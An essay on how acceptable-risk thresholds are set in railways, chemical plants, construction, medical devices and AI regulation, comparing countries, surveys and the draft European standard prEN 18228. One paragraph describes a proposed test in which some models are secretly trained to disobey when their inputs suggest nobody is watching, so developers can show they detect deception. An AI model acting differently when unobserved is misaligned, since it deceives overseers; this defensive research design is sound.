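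Supporters of fixed limits can reply that a limit is useful even with a poor estimate, because it also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the biological attack example, the risk is somewhere between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 240 million, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. If the regulator has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, it cannot, and the developer may release the model. If the burden is instead on the developer to prove that the model is within the limit, the same evidence is not enough, and the developer must add safeguards or find better evidence. OSHA's benzene rule was struck down in 1980 because the burden of proof was on the agency.

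A crude estimate is sometimes enough to show that a risk is too high. *Affirmative safety* cites a 2023 statement by Amodei, the head of an AI company, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10% to 25%. That figure was for AI as a whole, not for one model. But if it is anywhere near right, the total risk is at least 10,000 times a limit of 1 in 100,000, so there is no need to settle whether the limit should be ten times higher or lower.

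One objection to shifting the burden is that it could turn a limit into a ban. Under the bound on doubt described earlier, an assessor would need to be more than 99.999% confident in the safety argument to guarantee a risk below 1 in 100,000. Nobody has that much confidence in any argument about frontier models. Developers would also be tempted to produce the number they need. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty in its estimates and present the result with "an added veneer of plausibility".

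They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them for now. If a company's risk estimate exceeded the threshold, it might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or let outsiders run further tests. This is a reasonable start, and it would at least make companies write down a number and defend it, but it is too weak for the worst cases. When a developer can't show that a model is unlikely to cause mass deaths, someone other than the developer should have to approve its release.

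A strict burden of proof would not stop every model either. A developer could still argue that its model is too weak to do much harm, which is broadly why METR accepted Anthropic's rating. For stronger models, *Affirmative safety* describes the kind of evidence that could replace that argument. Testers would build perhaps 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, but secretly train some of them to disobey when their inputs suggest nobody is watching. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models by examining their internal workings, repeatedly and in different settings. If its methods failed, the developer would have little basis for claiming that its own model was not deceptive, even if that model had behaved well in every trial.

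## How societies differ on what risk is acceptable

Countries disagree about risk limits in older industries, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, so a regulator who wanted to copy one for AI would have to choose among them. Some of that disagreement is about values, but much of it comes from how each country measures risk, writes its laws and pays for safety.

### Three rules in one railway standard

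German railway engineers have a rule that starts from the risks children already face. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 4. Risk acceptance criteria*, explain that it counts deaths from technology in a broad sense, including work, transport, machines and sport. In developed countries these deaths are rarest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. Engineers call this rate the minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. A new transport system must not raise it significantly, and the rule sets the most it may add at 1 in 100,000 a year per person:

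(1/100,000) ÷ (2/10,000) = 5%

The rule leaves out illness, although the word "endogenous" suggests it. It also ignores what the new system replaces and what a safer one would cost, so an engineer can apply it with a single number. That number is out of date, though. In England and Wales, fewer than 1 in 10,000 children aged 5 to 14 now die each year from all causes. Five per cent of that rate would be less than 5 in a million, or under half the present limit. The limit also applies to each system separately, so a child exposed to 20 new systems, each at the limit, would face twice the original risk.

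CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of the European railway standard EN 50126, describes MEM in an annex next to ALARP and GAMAB (which this edition calls "GAME", for "at least equivalent"). The annex is only informative, and the standard sets no safety targets. Standards bodies in 34 countries must adopt the text unaltered, so British, French and German engineers can all follow EN 50126 fully and still disagree about whether a train is safe enough.

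The same rules also appear in work on AI. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) mentions both GAMAB and MEM when discussing acceptance criteria for automated driving.

### One tram, three verdicts

Imagine a city that replaces its trams with driverless ones. Someone who crosses the tracks every day would have an 8 in a million chance of being killed by a tram each year, up from 5 in a million with the old trams. Better sensors would reduce that to 4 in a million and would cost £300,000 a year.

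| Rule | What it requires here | Verdict on the tram at 8 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | No more than the old trams' 5 in a million | Fails |
| ALARP, with Britain's limits for the public | Below 100 in a million, and as low as reasonably practicable | The operator must fit the sensors |
| MEM | No more than 10 in a million | Passes |

GAMAB looks at overall risk, but the same people cross the tracks as before, so the individual figures are enough. For ALARP, suppose that 50,000 people cross the line regularly. The sensors would save:

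50,000 × 4/1,000,000 = 0.2 lives a year

At £2.5 million per death prevented, that is worth £500,000 a year. The sensors cost less than their benefit, so the operator would have to fit them even without the extra weight ALARP gives to safety. Once they are fitted, the tram satisfies all three rules.

MEM can also be the stricter rule. Suppose instead that the old trams had a risk of 20 in a million, the new ones have 12, and nobody knows an affordable way to make the new ones safer. The new trams pass GAMAB and ALARP but fail MEM. A manufacturer that could pick its rule after seeing the test results would often find one that its product passed, which is a good reason to make it choose beforehand.

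### Living next to a chemical plant

Countries differ more visibly over how much risk a factory may impose on its neighbours. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, compares the national criteria.

| | Highest yearly risk of death for a neighbour | Highest yearly frequency of an accident killing 50 or more |
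|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 in 10,000, and ALARP below that | 1 in 5,000 |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million for homes, schools and hospitals | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Flanders | 1 in 100,000 at the plant's boundary before extra duties apply | 1 in 250,000 |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| France | No single limit; a grid of probability and number of people exposed | Depends on the grid |
| Germany | None; safe distances from chosen accident scenarios | None |

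The Dutch, Flemish and Hong Kong figures in the last column come from formulas in which the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. In the Netherlands, the permitted frequency is 1/1,000 divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. In Hong Kong, such an accident need only be ten times as rare. The two governments therefore differ in how much worse they consider one large disaster to be than many small ones.

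French officials place each possible accident at a hazardous plant in a grid according to how probable it is and how many people it could kill or permanently injure. In some squares, they can approve the plant once its owner has taken every practicable safety measure. German officials choose particular accidents and calculate how far the heat, blast or poison would reach, using thresholds such as 1.6 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Where nobody has done the calculation, they use standard distances. German planners never have to say what chance of death is acceptable, but deciding which accidents are too unlikely to plan for is much the same judgement.

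The British limit on risk to a neighbour is a hundred times the Dutch one. The Dutch also calculate the risk for an imaginary person who stands outdoors at the same spot all year, which makes their limit stricter still. Yet *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that the two countries ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk, a result Ale called surprising.

The likely explanation is that the two countries use their limits differently. In the Netherlands, no new house may be built where the risk exceeds the limit. In Britain, as Berg (2008) notes in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, strict use of ALARP keeps actual risks far below the limit. Berg also found that countries express their safety goals for nuclear power in many forms, and that Germany had set no numerical goals, but that the various criteria describe largely comparable levels of safety.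 Ranking these countries by the numbers in their regulations would therefore exaggerate how much they disagree.

Limits also differ within a country. Ale, Hartford and Slater, in *Living with legacy risk*, trace how this happened in the Netherlands. After a flood killed 1,835 people in 1953, a commission designed the sea defences for a flood probability of 1 in 10,000, which some historians suggest it chose because it was a nice number. Officials later based the limit for industry partly on the flood risk, which they believed was very low, but it turned out to be higher than they thought. In 2013 the government set the limit for drowning in a flood at 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the industrial limit, arguing that floods are natural and that reducing the risk further would cost too much.

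Gas extraction caused earthquakes in Groningen. Because they were man-made, the industrial limit should have applied by the government's own reasoning. But meeting it would have meant demolishing and rebuilding people's houses, and the government used the flood limit instead. Cost explains that choice better than any Dutch attitude to risk does.

Even a shared principle can produce different limits. Europe's railways and air traffic controllers both aim for continuous improvement. Spouge and Skjong note that the railways in effect hold each traveller's risk steady, so total deaths may rise as traffic grows. Air traffic controllers aim to stop the number of accidents from rising, so if flights double, the risk per flight has to halve.

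### Chosen, familiar and dreaded risks

In an influential 1969 study, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. British regulators make a similar but much smaller distinction, allowing workers ten times the risk they allow the public.

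Starr inferred which risks people accept from the ones they live with, but people may not know about those risks or may have no alternative. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and how much control people had over it.

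Two factors explained most of the variation. One was dread, which was high for risks that people saw as catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening. The other was how unknown the risk was, to science or to the people exposed. These factors help explain why nuclear power can frighten people more than cars do, although cars kill far more people.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. After 35 years, people still ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order. They gave nuclear power an average risk rating of 64 and motor vehicles 50. Dread had become more influential, and it now depended more on whether people chose the risk and could control it. Both samples were small, but the close agreement between such different groups is impressive.

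*Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* (Weber and Ancker, 2010) lists studies that also found the two factors in Canada, France, Hong Kong, Hungary, Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Sweden. But people in different countries place the same hazard differently on these factors. Japanese students, unlike Americans, thought of nuclear hazards as old and well known, presumably because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hong Kong students, surveyed shortly after a public campaign about heroin, rated illegal drugs as more dangerous than Americans did. Hungarians worried more about everyday dangers such as driving, whereas Americans worried more about advanced technology.

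People in different countries seem to fear the same qualities in a hazard, but history and the news affect which hazards they think have those qualities. AI could easily seem frightening, since it is new, hard to understand and often imposed on people who never asked for it. It could also become familiar within a few years, as cars did, without becoming any safer.

The theory predicts individuals' judgments much less well. The original studies averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard, which hides most of the disagreement between people. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of the theory, estimated that the usual scales explain only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individuals think something is.

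Weber and Ancker add that people who respond differently to a risk usually disagree about how large it is, and differ much less in how willing they are to bear a risk of a given size. Weber and Christopher Hsee tested this in 1998 with students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland. The Chinese students would pay the most for risky investments, but mainly because they judged them to be less risky. The study covered only financial risk, so its findings may not apply to dangerous machines. Still, a nation that adopts a technology quickly is not necessarily "risk-loving", because its people may see less risk in it.

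### Worldviews and legal traditions

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky disagreed with psychologists about why people worry about some risks more than others. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they argued that communities pick out the dangers that threaten their way of life. Later researchers used this idea to write a questionnaire that sorts people by worldview. People who value rank and order ("hierarchists") tend to trust experts with technology and to worry more about social deviance. "Individualists" see risk as opportunity. "Egalitarians" distrust technologies that could harm the poor or the environment.

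This fits some familiar arguments about AI. An egalitarian may object to a recruitment tool because it could disadvantage people who are already badly off, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. An individualist may object more to the tool being regulated than to the tool itself.

The evidence for the theory is weaker. A study of students in southern California found broadly the differences it predicts, with individualists rating nearly everything as less risky than other groups did. But Weber and Ancker report criticism of the questionnaire, the data and the statistics, and doubts about whether the questionnaire measures culture at all. Sjöberg estimates that worldview scales explain at most about a tenth of the variation in perceived risk. The scales also classify individuals, and every country has hierarchists and egalitarians, so the theory does little to explain why the Dutch limit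 differs from the British one.

Legal traditions help explain why the Dutch and British approaches to risk differ. Ale and colleagues connect the Dutch limits to the Roman law tradition, in which whatever the law doesn't forbid is allowed. Companies and residents therefore want to know exactly where the line is. In the common law tradition, judges settle what is reasonable case by case, which suits the British requirement that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Dutch system is more predictable for companies. The British system keeps pushing risk down, but it depends on a well-informed regulator who is willing to argue.

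According to Spouge and Skjong, American risk criteria avoid the words "acceptable", "tolerable" and "negligible" for legal reasons. If a company had written "three deaths a year are acceptable", a lawyer could quote it to a jury in a liability case.

The legal explanation has been tested across countries less often than the psychological one, and the comparison of Britain and the Netherlands only partly supports it. The two countries' laws explain why their rules look different, but the resulting levels of risk were similar. A larger comparison counts against simple national stereotypes. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) picked 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 they had compiled, and judged whether Europe or the United States had regulated each more strictly from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, though Europe had become slightly stricter since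 about 1990. Europeans have been more cautious about genetically modified food, for example, and Americans about teenage drinking and the approval of new drugs.

### What surveys show about AI

Public attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 countries and Americans separately. Across countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. In the United States and Italy, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea, where most people said they were equally concerned and excited.

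Other surveys find that people in poorer countries are more positive about AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks.

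The Chinese figure may not represent the country as a whole. Ipsos recruits its respondents online and warns that in several countries, including China, its respondents are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. Pew's survey, which relied less on people recruited online, didn't include China.

These surveys also had no question about how much risk people would accept. "Concerned" can mean worried about losing a job, fake videos or human extinction. A concerned Italian may still want a hospital to use an AI program that halves missed cancers, and an excited Indonesian may want AI banned from courtrooms.

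Suppose a government plans to offer everyone a free medical chatbot. One woman opposes it because she believes it misses one stroke in ten, when tests show that it misses one in a thousand. Her disagreement is factual, so better evidence could settle it. A second person accepts the test results but calls the chatbot unsafe because it discusses contraception with teenagers. He counts as a harm something others see as a benefit, so evidence about strokes won't change his mind. A third agrees with both of them about the chatbot's faults but wants it anyway, because the nearest doctor is a day's journey away and she thinks the benefit justifies the risk.

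Opinion surveys mix these reasons together, although they call for different responses. The third person's values may not be unusual. Someone in Oslo with the same values might reject the chatbot because Oslo has plenty of doctors. Such differences in circumstances could explain some of the gap between rich and poor countries, though the surveys can't show how much. People who expect the authorities to catch a dangerous product can also reasonably worry less about it, and this trust varies by country. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks.

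### Rating the same answer or image

Researchers can study this disagreement more directly by showing everyone the same AI output. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) did this with DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. In the other, 123 American raters of different ethnic groups, ages and genders each judged the same 350 conversations. At the time, researchers usually asked a few raters and kept the majority answer, which would have hidden any pattern in who disagreed.

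Homan and colleagues analysed DICES and found that gender affected raters' judgements more in some ethnic groups than in others, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. A company that compared men with women and, separately, one ethnic group with another could have missed this.

The chatbots in DICES are now several generations old, but newer work on images has found similar disagreement. For the DIVE dataset, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) recruited about 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge roughly 1,000 images generated by AI from written prompts. The groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the images. These differences varied by type of harm and didn't match those found in earlier studies of text. The participants also judged differently from professional raters trained on a safety policy, so a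 company that relies only on its own trained raters may be measuring agreement with its policy.

These differences are statistically significant but not necessarily large. Hu and Collier (2024) found that in existing datasets of judgements about things such as offensiveness, raters' demographic, social and behavioural details explained less than 10% of the variation in their answers. In a reanalysis of DICES, Movva and colleagues (2024) found that a typical rater's judgements correlated at only 0.51 with the average of everyone's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also found that judgements varied a lot between people of the same ethnicity and gender.

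A small difference between groups can change a decision. Suppose that 45% of one group and 55% of another group of the same size call an image unsafe. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in the answers, but a developer who follows the majority would allow the image after asking the first group and block it after asking the second.

D3CODE allows a broader comparison between countries than either dataset, though it covers offensive comments rather than AI outputs. Davani and colleagues (2024) had more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rate about 4,500 sentences, and asked them about their moral values, such as how much they cared about purity or loyalty. The ratings varied considerably by region, but people's individual moral values also influenced them, so two people in different countries who both care strongly about loyalty may agree more than two neighbours do.

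These raters disagreed mostly about which outputs count as harmful. Nobody told them how often the model produced such images or what the model was useful for, so their answers can't show how much risk they would accept for a benefit.

### The Chinese word for safety

Governments also disagree about which harms belong under "safety", and translation can hide the disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan*, like the German *Sicherheit*, covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). A Chinese and an American official can therefore both sign a statement on "AI safety" with different lists of harms in mind.

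China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists a wide range of risks. Some are failures that Western engineers would recognise, such as unreliable outputs, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and models whose decisions nobody can explain. The list also includes cyberattacks, leaked data, disrupted supplies of chips and software, and help with making biological or chemical weapons. Under "cognitive" risks, it includes the use of AI to spread false information, interfere in a country's internal affairs and trap people in "information cocoons" that show them only what they already like. It also includes challenges to the traditional social order and the possibility that AI will one day escape human control.

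A second version, from September 2025, gives more attention to loss of control and to the risks of models that anyone can download. It also adds wider social effects, including effects on jobs and on people who become dependent on human-like chatbots.

A related Chinese standard for generative AI services shows how the choice of harms affects a test. The official English title of the 2024 version translates *anquan* as "security", although the framework's English title translates the same word as "safety". The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Developers must test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They must also check that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

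The standard doesn't demand zero failures. An engineer in Paris might find its tolerances reasonable, or even lax for an answer that could kill someone, and still object to treating criticism of a government as a safety failure. The two sides would miss their main disagreement, which is over what counts as a failure, if they discussed only the percentages. Both would still want to stop a model from helping to make a nerve agent or escaping human control.

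The framework shows what Chinese officials consider dangerous, but it is poor evidence of what the Chinese public thinks. Similarly, the EU's AI Act can't show what risks ordinary EU citizens would accept.

### Most of the disagreement is at home

Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much attitudes vary within countries. The United States and South Korea were at opposite ends of its survey, with 50% and 16% mainly concerned about AI. Imagine a room with equal numbers of people from both. If p is the share who are mainly concerned, statisticians measure the variation in a yes-or-no answer like this one as p × (1 − p):

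Among the Americans: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.250

Among the South Koreans: 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134

Average within a country: 0.192

In the whole room, where p is 0.33: 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221

About 87% of the variation (0.192 ÷ 0.221) is between people of the same nationality, even though these countries were chosen to be as different as possible. The share would be higher for two more typical countries. One question can't represent all attitudes to AI, and the result would be different for a subject on which a country is nearly unanimous. But this result is consistent with what the rater studies found about ethnicity and gender.

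Some divisions within countries follow status and power. Weber and Ancker describe a pattern in US studies in which well-educated, well-paid, conservative white men see most risks as smaller and easier to manage than everyone else does. They may see risks this way because they have more control over the hazards. If such men also write the safety standards, the national level of acceptable risk may reflect their views more than those of the rest of the population.

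The psychologist Bernd Rohrmann has suggested that professional and political groups can also resemble their counterparts abroad more than their own neighbours. A radiologist in Seoul and one in Chicago may worry about the same failures of the same software. National averages are still useful for predicting whether a law will be popular, but they are a poor guide to what a particular user will accept. A developer who assumed that no South Korean was mainly concerned about AI would be wrong about one in six, and either assumption about an American would be wrong about half the time.

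## How standards handle differing values, and who decides

When people disagree this much within one country, a standard for 30 countries can't simply adopt one nation's view of acceptable risk. Its drafters can prescribe a process without setting a level of risk, or refer to society's values without stating them. They can also agree on a method and let each government supply the numbers, or set a minimum that stricter countries may exceed.

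### Four ways to write one standard

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, requires makers of medical devices to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A maker of insulin pumps and a maker of hip implants can therefore follow the same steps and use much the same paperwork in many countries. But two makers of the same kind of pump can accept different risks, and a hospital can't tell from their certificates which accepted more.

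ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, requires the absence of "unreasonable" risk, which it defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This wording can stay the same while society changes, but no engineer could test a brake controller against it. The committee therefore added tables. Engineers grade each malfunction on factors such as severity, and the tables convert those grades into one of four integrity levels. At the strictest level, the standard suggests that dangerous random hardware faults should occur less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers in Detroit and Stuttgart can therefore work to roughly the same level, which makes parts easy to trade. The tables also contain a moral judgement, which few drivers will ever see.

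The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for designing buildings and bridges, let each country choose its own numbers. All countries use the same equations but fill in roughly 1,500 "nationally determined parameters" themselves. Some of these reflect geography, such as the weight of snow on a roof. Others reflect how much safety a country wants to pay for. In the first edition, which a second is now replacing, one formula combines a building's own weight, G, with the weight of the people and furniture in it, Q:

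1.35 × ξ × G + 1.5 × Q

The European text recommends a value of 0.85 for ξ, but Britain chose 0.925. For a column that supports 100 tonnes of building and 50 tonnes of people and furniture, the design loads are:

European recommendation: 1.35 × 0.85 × 100 + 1.5 × 50 ≈ 190 tonnes

Britain: 1.35 × 0.925 × 100 + 1.5 × 50 ≈ 200 tonnes

The British column has to be about 5% stronger. Anyone can look up the difference and ask the British authorities to justify it. But a firm working in several countries has to learn each country's annex.

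EU law on workers' health sets a common minimum, and national governments may be stricter. Since April 2026, employers must keep benzene in workplace air at or below 0.2 parts per million, a limit the Netherlands already had when the EU's was still 1. Different national rules work well for workplaces, which stay in one country, but for goods they would obstruct trade because a manufacturer would have to check 27 sets of rules. The AI Act makes the same distinction. It mostly prevents governments from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, but lets them pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

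| Method | Clarity for engineers | Comparing products | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only (ISO 14971) | Clear steps but no target | Hard unless makers publish their criteria | Easy |
| Society's values (ISO 26262) | Vague without the tables | Fairly easy when everyone uses the same tables | Easy |
| National numbers (Eurocodes) | Clear within each country | Easy for anyone who has the annexes | Extra work in each country |
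| Common minimum (EU benzene limit) | Clear | Easy for the minimum | Difficult if applied to goods |

### The draft European standard on AI risk

Europe's main standard on AI risk, the draft prEN 18228, uses the medical-device approach. It covers Article 9 of the AI Act, on reducing risk. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that conforms to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the Commission's request for the AI standards.

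*AI Risk Management* has nearly the same sentence in its scope as ISO 14971, with "providers" instead of "manufacturers", and some of its definitions come from medical-device documents. But people agree much less about what counts as harm from software that watches students for signs of cheating than doctors, patients and manufacturers do about harm from a pacemaker.

Clause 4.2.2 requires the provider to have a policy for establishing its risk criteria. Clause 4.4.2 covers the process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk. Clause 4.4.3 separately covers the process for overall residual risk, which is what remains when the provider considers all the risks together.

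Suppose a company sells cameras that use AI to detect falls in care homes. Its policy might be to accept no more risk than the best existing alarms carry. From this it derives a limit for each hazard of 1 serious harm a year per 10,000 residents. It identifies eight hazards, such as missing a fall in the dark or drawing a nurse away from someone else with a false alarm, and estimates the risk from each at 0.8. Each risk is within the limit, but together they come to:

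8 × 0.8 = 6.4 serious harms a year per 10,000 residents

If the company's overall limit is 5, the product fails. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes that a provider may not put a system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable. An overall limit also prevents a company from getting a hazard accepted by splitting it in two. If missed falls caused 1.6 serious harms, a company could list falls missed by day and by night as separate hazards of 0.8 each, and both would pass individually.

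This total leaves out the residents' privacy, because nobody has a common scale for measuring a broken hip and being filmed undressed. Annex C of the draft covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interfering with them.

Rights vary within the EU. In 1994 the authorities in Bonn banned a laser-tag game because they thought that playing at killing people offended human dignity. A British company supplied the equipment, and the game was legal in Britain. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban in 2004, ruling that member states need not all share one conception of how to protect dignity. Likewise, an interference with rights that one country accepts may be unlawful in another, in which case an AI provider that sells across Europe has to follow the strictest view everywhere or sell different versions.

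Engineers have little experience judging risks to fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards and the CE mark to certify compliance with these rights. In a thread on a standards forum, *Could you suggest methods to define acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights?*, Robles answered that this often involves "subjective values and societal norms", and referred the reader to a paper on using AI to manage computer networks.

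Annex D covers objective evidence for the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support "the existence or verity of something", obtained through observation, measurement, tests or other means. The camera company could collect data on how many falls nurses miss now, how well rival products perform and what risks residents say they would accept. But no data can prove that residents ought to accept a given risk. A criterion can be objective, in that two auditors would agree on whether a product meets it, and still be far too lax.

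Both annexes are informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without following them. The draft also calls for providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as currently accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry about letting large companies set the standard applies here too.

This approach may not meet the European Commission's criteria for approving standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it would use a checklist under which a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. prEN 18228 lets the provider choose the level of risk, and it has clauses on management's responsibilities and the competence of staff. The Commission could reject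 the draft if it read the checklist strictly. But the Commission has since approved a standard on quality management for AI, which also regulates how companies work, so it probably won't be that strict.

### Progress and comments

The enquiry on prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, in which national standards bodies vote and comment on the draft, began on 7 May 2026. Germany's public comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to the German listing. The standard was still a draft at the start of December. The Slovenian catalogue lists its publication date as 30 March 2027, about eight months before Article 9 begins to apply. The Commission would have to assess and cite the standard in that time.

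Trade unions had already commented on an earlier version. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, a task force of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) met in June 2025 to review the drafts on risk and quality management, then sent its comments to the working group responsible for both.

Objectors can stop a draft standard from passing, as they did with prEN 18286, the quality management draft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft attracted 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few countries voted for it, and those that did had too small a share of the population. CEN and CENELEC then reworked it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

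Objections to the risk standard may have less effect on its first edition if it narrowly passes its enquiry than if it fails. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if they pass their enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. It may not apply to the risk standard, because the Lithuanian listing for *AI Risk Management* still includes a formal vote.

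The May 2026 draft of the risk standard removes a note about consultation from the definition of "verification". CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) quotes the note from the earlier version. According to the note, checks on risks to fundamental rights can include consulting people who may be affected, or groups that represent them, "taking due account of local variation" across the region. It also suggested a review by independent experts. The note was only a suggestion, but it described a way for local values to influence the result.

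### NIST's risk tolerance

NIST's framework gives organisations even more freedom by leaving them to define their own risk tolerance. NIST expects this tolerance to depend on the use, the law and industry norms, and to change over time.

This resembles the European draft, except that NIST's risk tolerance concerns an organisation's own objectives, while prEN 18228 is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". But NIST also asks organisations to document the residual risks to buyers and users, so a conscientious American company might produce much the same paperwork as a European one.

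NIST's framework and the EU's rules differ more in their consequences. NIST's framework is voluntary, and a company that tolerates a great deal of risk can follow it as faithfully as one that tolerates very little. In the EU, a provider that judges its system's overall residual risk unacceptable is not allowed to sell it, and if the provider judges the risk acceptable, a regulator can challenge that judgment.

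### Letting the developer decide

The central objection to a standard that sets no level of acceptable risk is that a company can save money by accepting more risk on other people's behalf. Suppose two companies sell fall detectors. One accepts that its product will miss 1 fall in 50, and the other accepts 1 in 500. In a large care home with 200 falls a year, the first product will miss about 4 a year and the second about 2 every five years. Both companies could have written criteria and a file of evidence, but residents using the first product bear the extra risk while its maker keeps any money it saved on development.

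In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that a society should decide democratically how much harm to human life it accepts. They say that since the Cold War, nuclear and defence engineers have followed risk thresholds that society accepted, but that governments have not agreed on any for AI. AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead, and Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of an arms race and existential risk has skewed them. They call this "safety revisionism", in which vague new terms replace established safety methods and make it easier to rush AI into military use. They want general-purpose models in defence systems to meet the safety thresholds that already apply there.

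That demand is persuasive, because a faulty part endangers a weapon's crew just as much when it is a language model. But the older thresholds were less democratic than the argument implies. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, or about 5 in 10 million a year. Appointed commissioners chose this figure after inviting public comments, but they published it, and Congress could have overruled them. A company that sets its own criterion in a confidential file doesn't meet even this modest standard.

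The problem is harder for rights, because people also disagree about what to measure. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) examines risks to fundamental rights and values such as dignity, privacy and fairness. It describes several moral choices that risk regulation requires, including choosing the metric, balancing conflicting values and setting the acceptable level of risk. A recruitment tool could have equal error rates for men and women but still select fewer women, so whoever chooses the metric partly decides whether the tool is acceptable before anyone sets a threshold.

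In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they conclude that this is too simple, and that the public may trust bad systems or distrust good ones whatever the experts decide. If a care home has covered up accidents, for example, families may reasonably distrust its fall detector however few falls it misses. This is a good reason not to advertise compliance with prEN 18228 as proof of trustworthiness, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

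### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes Europe's AI standards, has long been controversial. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The group complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work.

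The Commission replied that more than half of the experts represent civil society, public authorities or academia, or are independent. Its figure comes from a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group. The two counts may differ partly because some "independents" are consultants. Outsiders can't check this because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

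Consumers, workers and small firms do have representatives. ANEC, the consumer group, has experts in every working group. ETUC, the trade union group, leads the inclusiveness group, and Small Business Standards convenes the working group writing prEN 18228. But funding is limited, and the EU gives ETUC only about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including AI. The Commission argues that industry has to be closely involved, because turning a law into technical requirements takes specialist knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. That argument holds for deciding how to test a fall detector, but not for deciding how many missed falls are acceptable.

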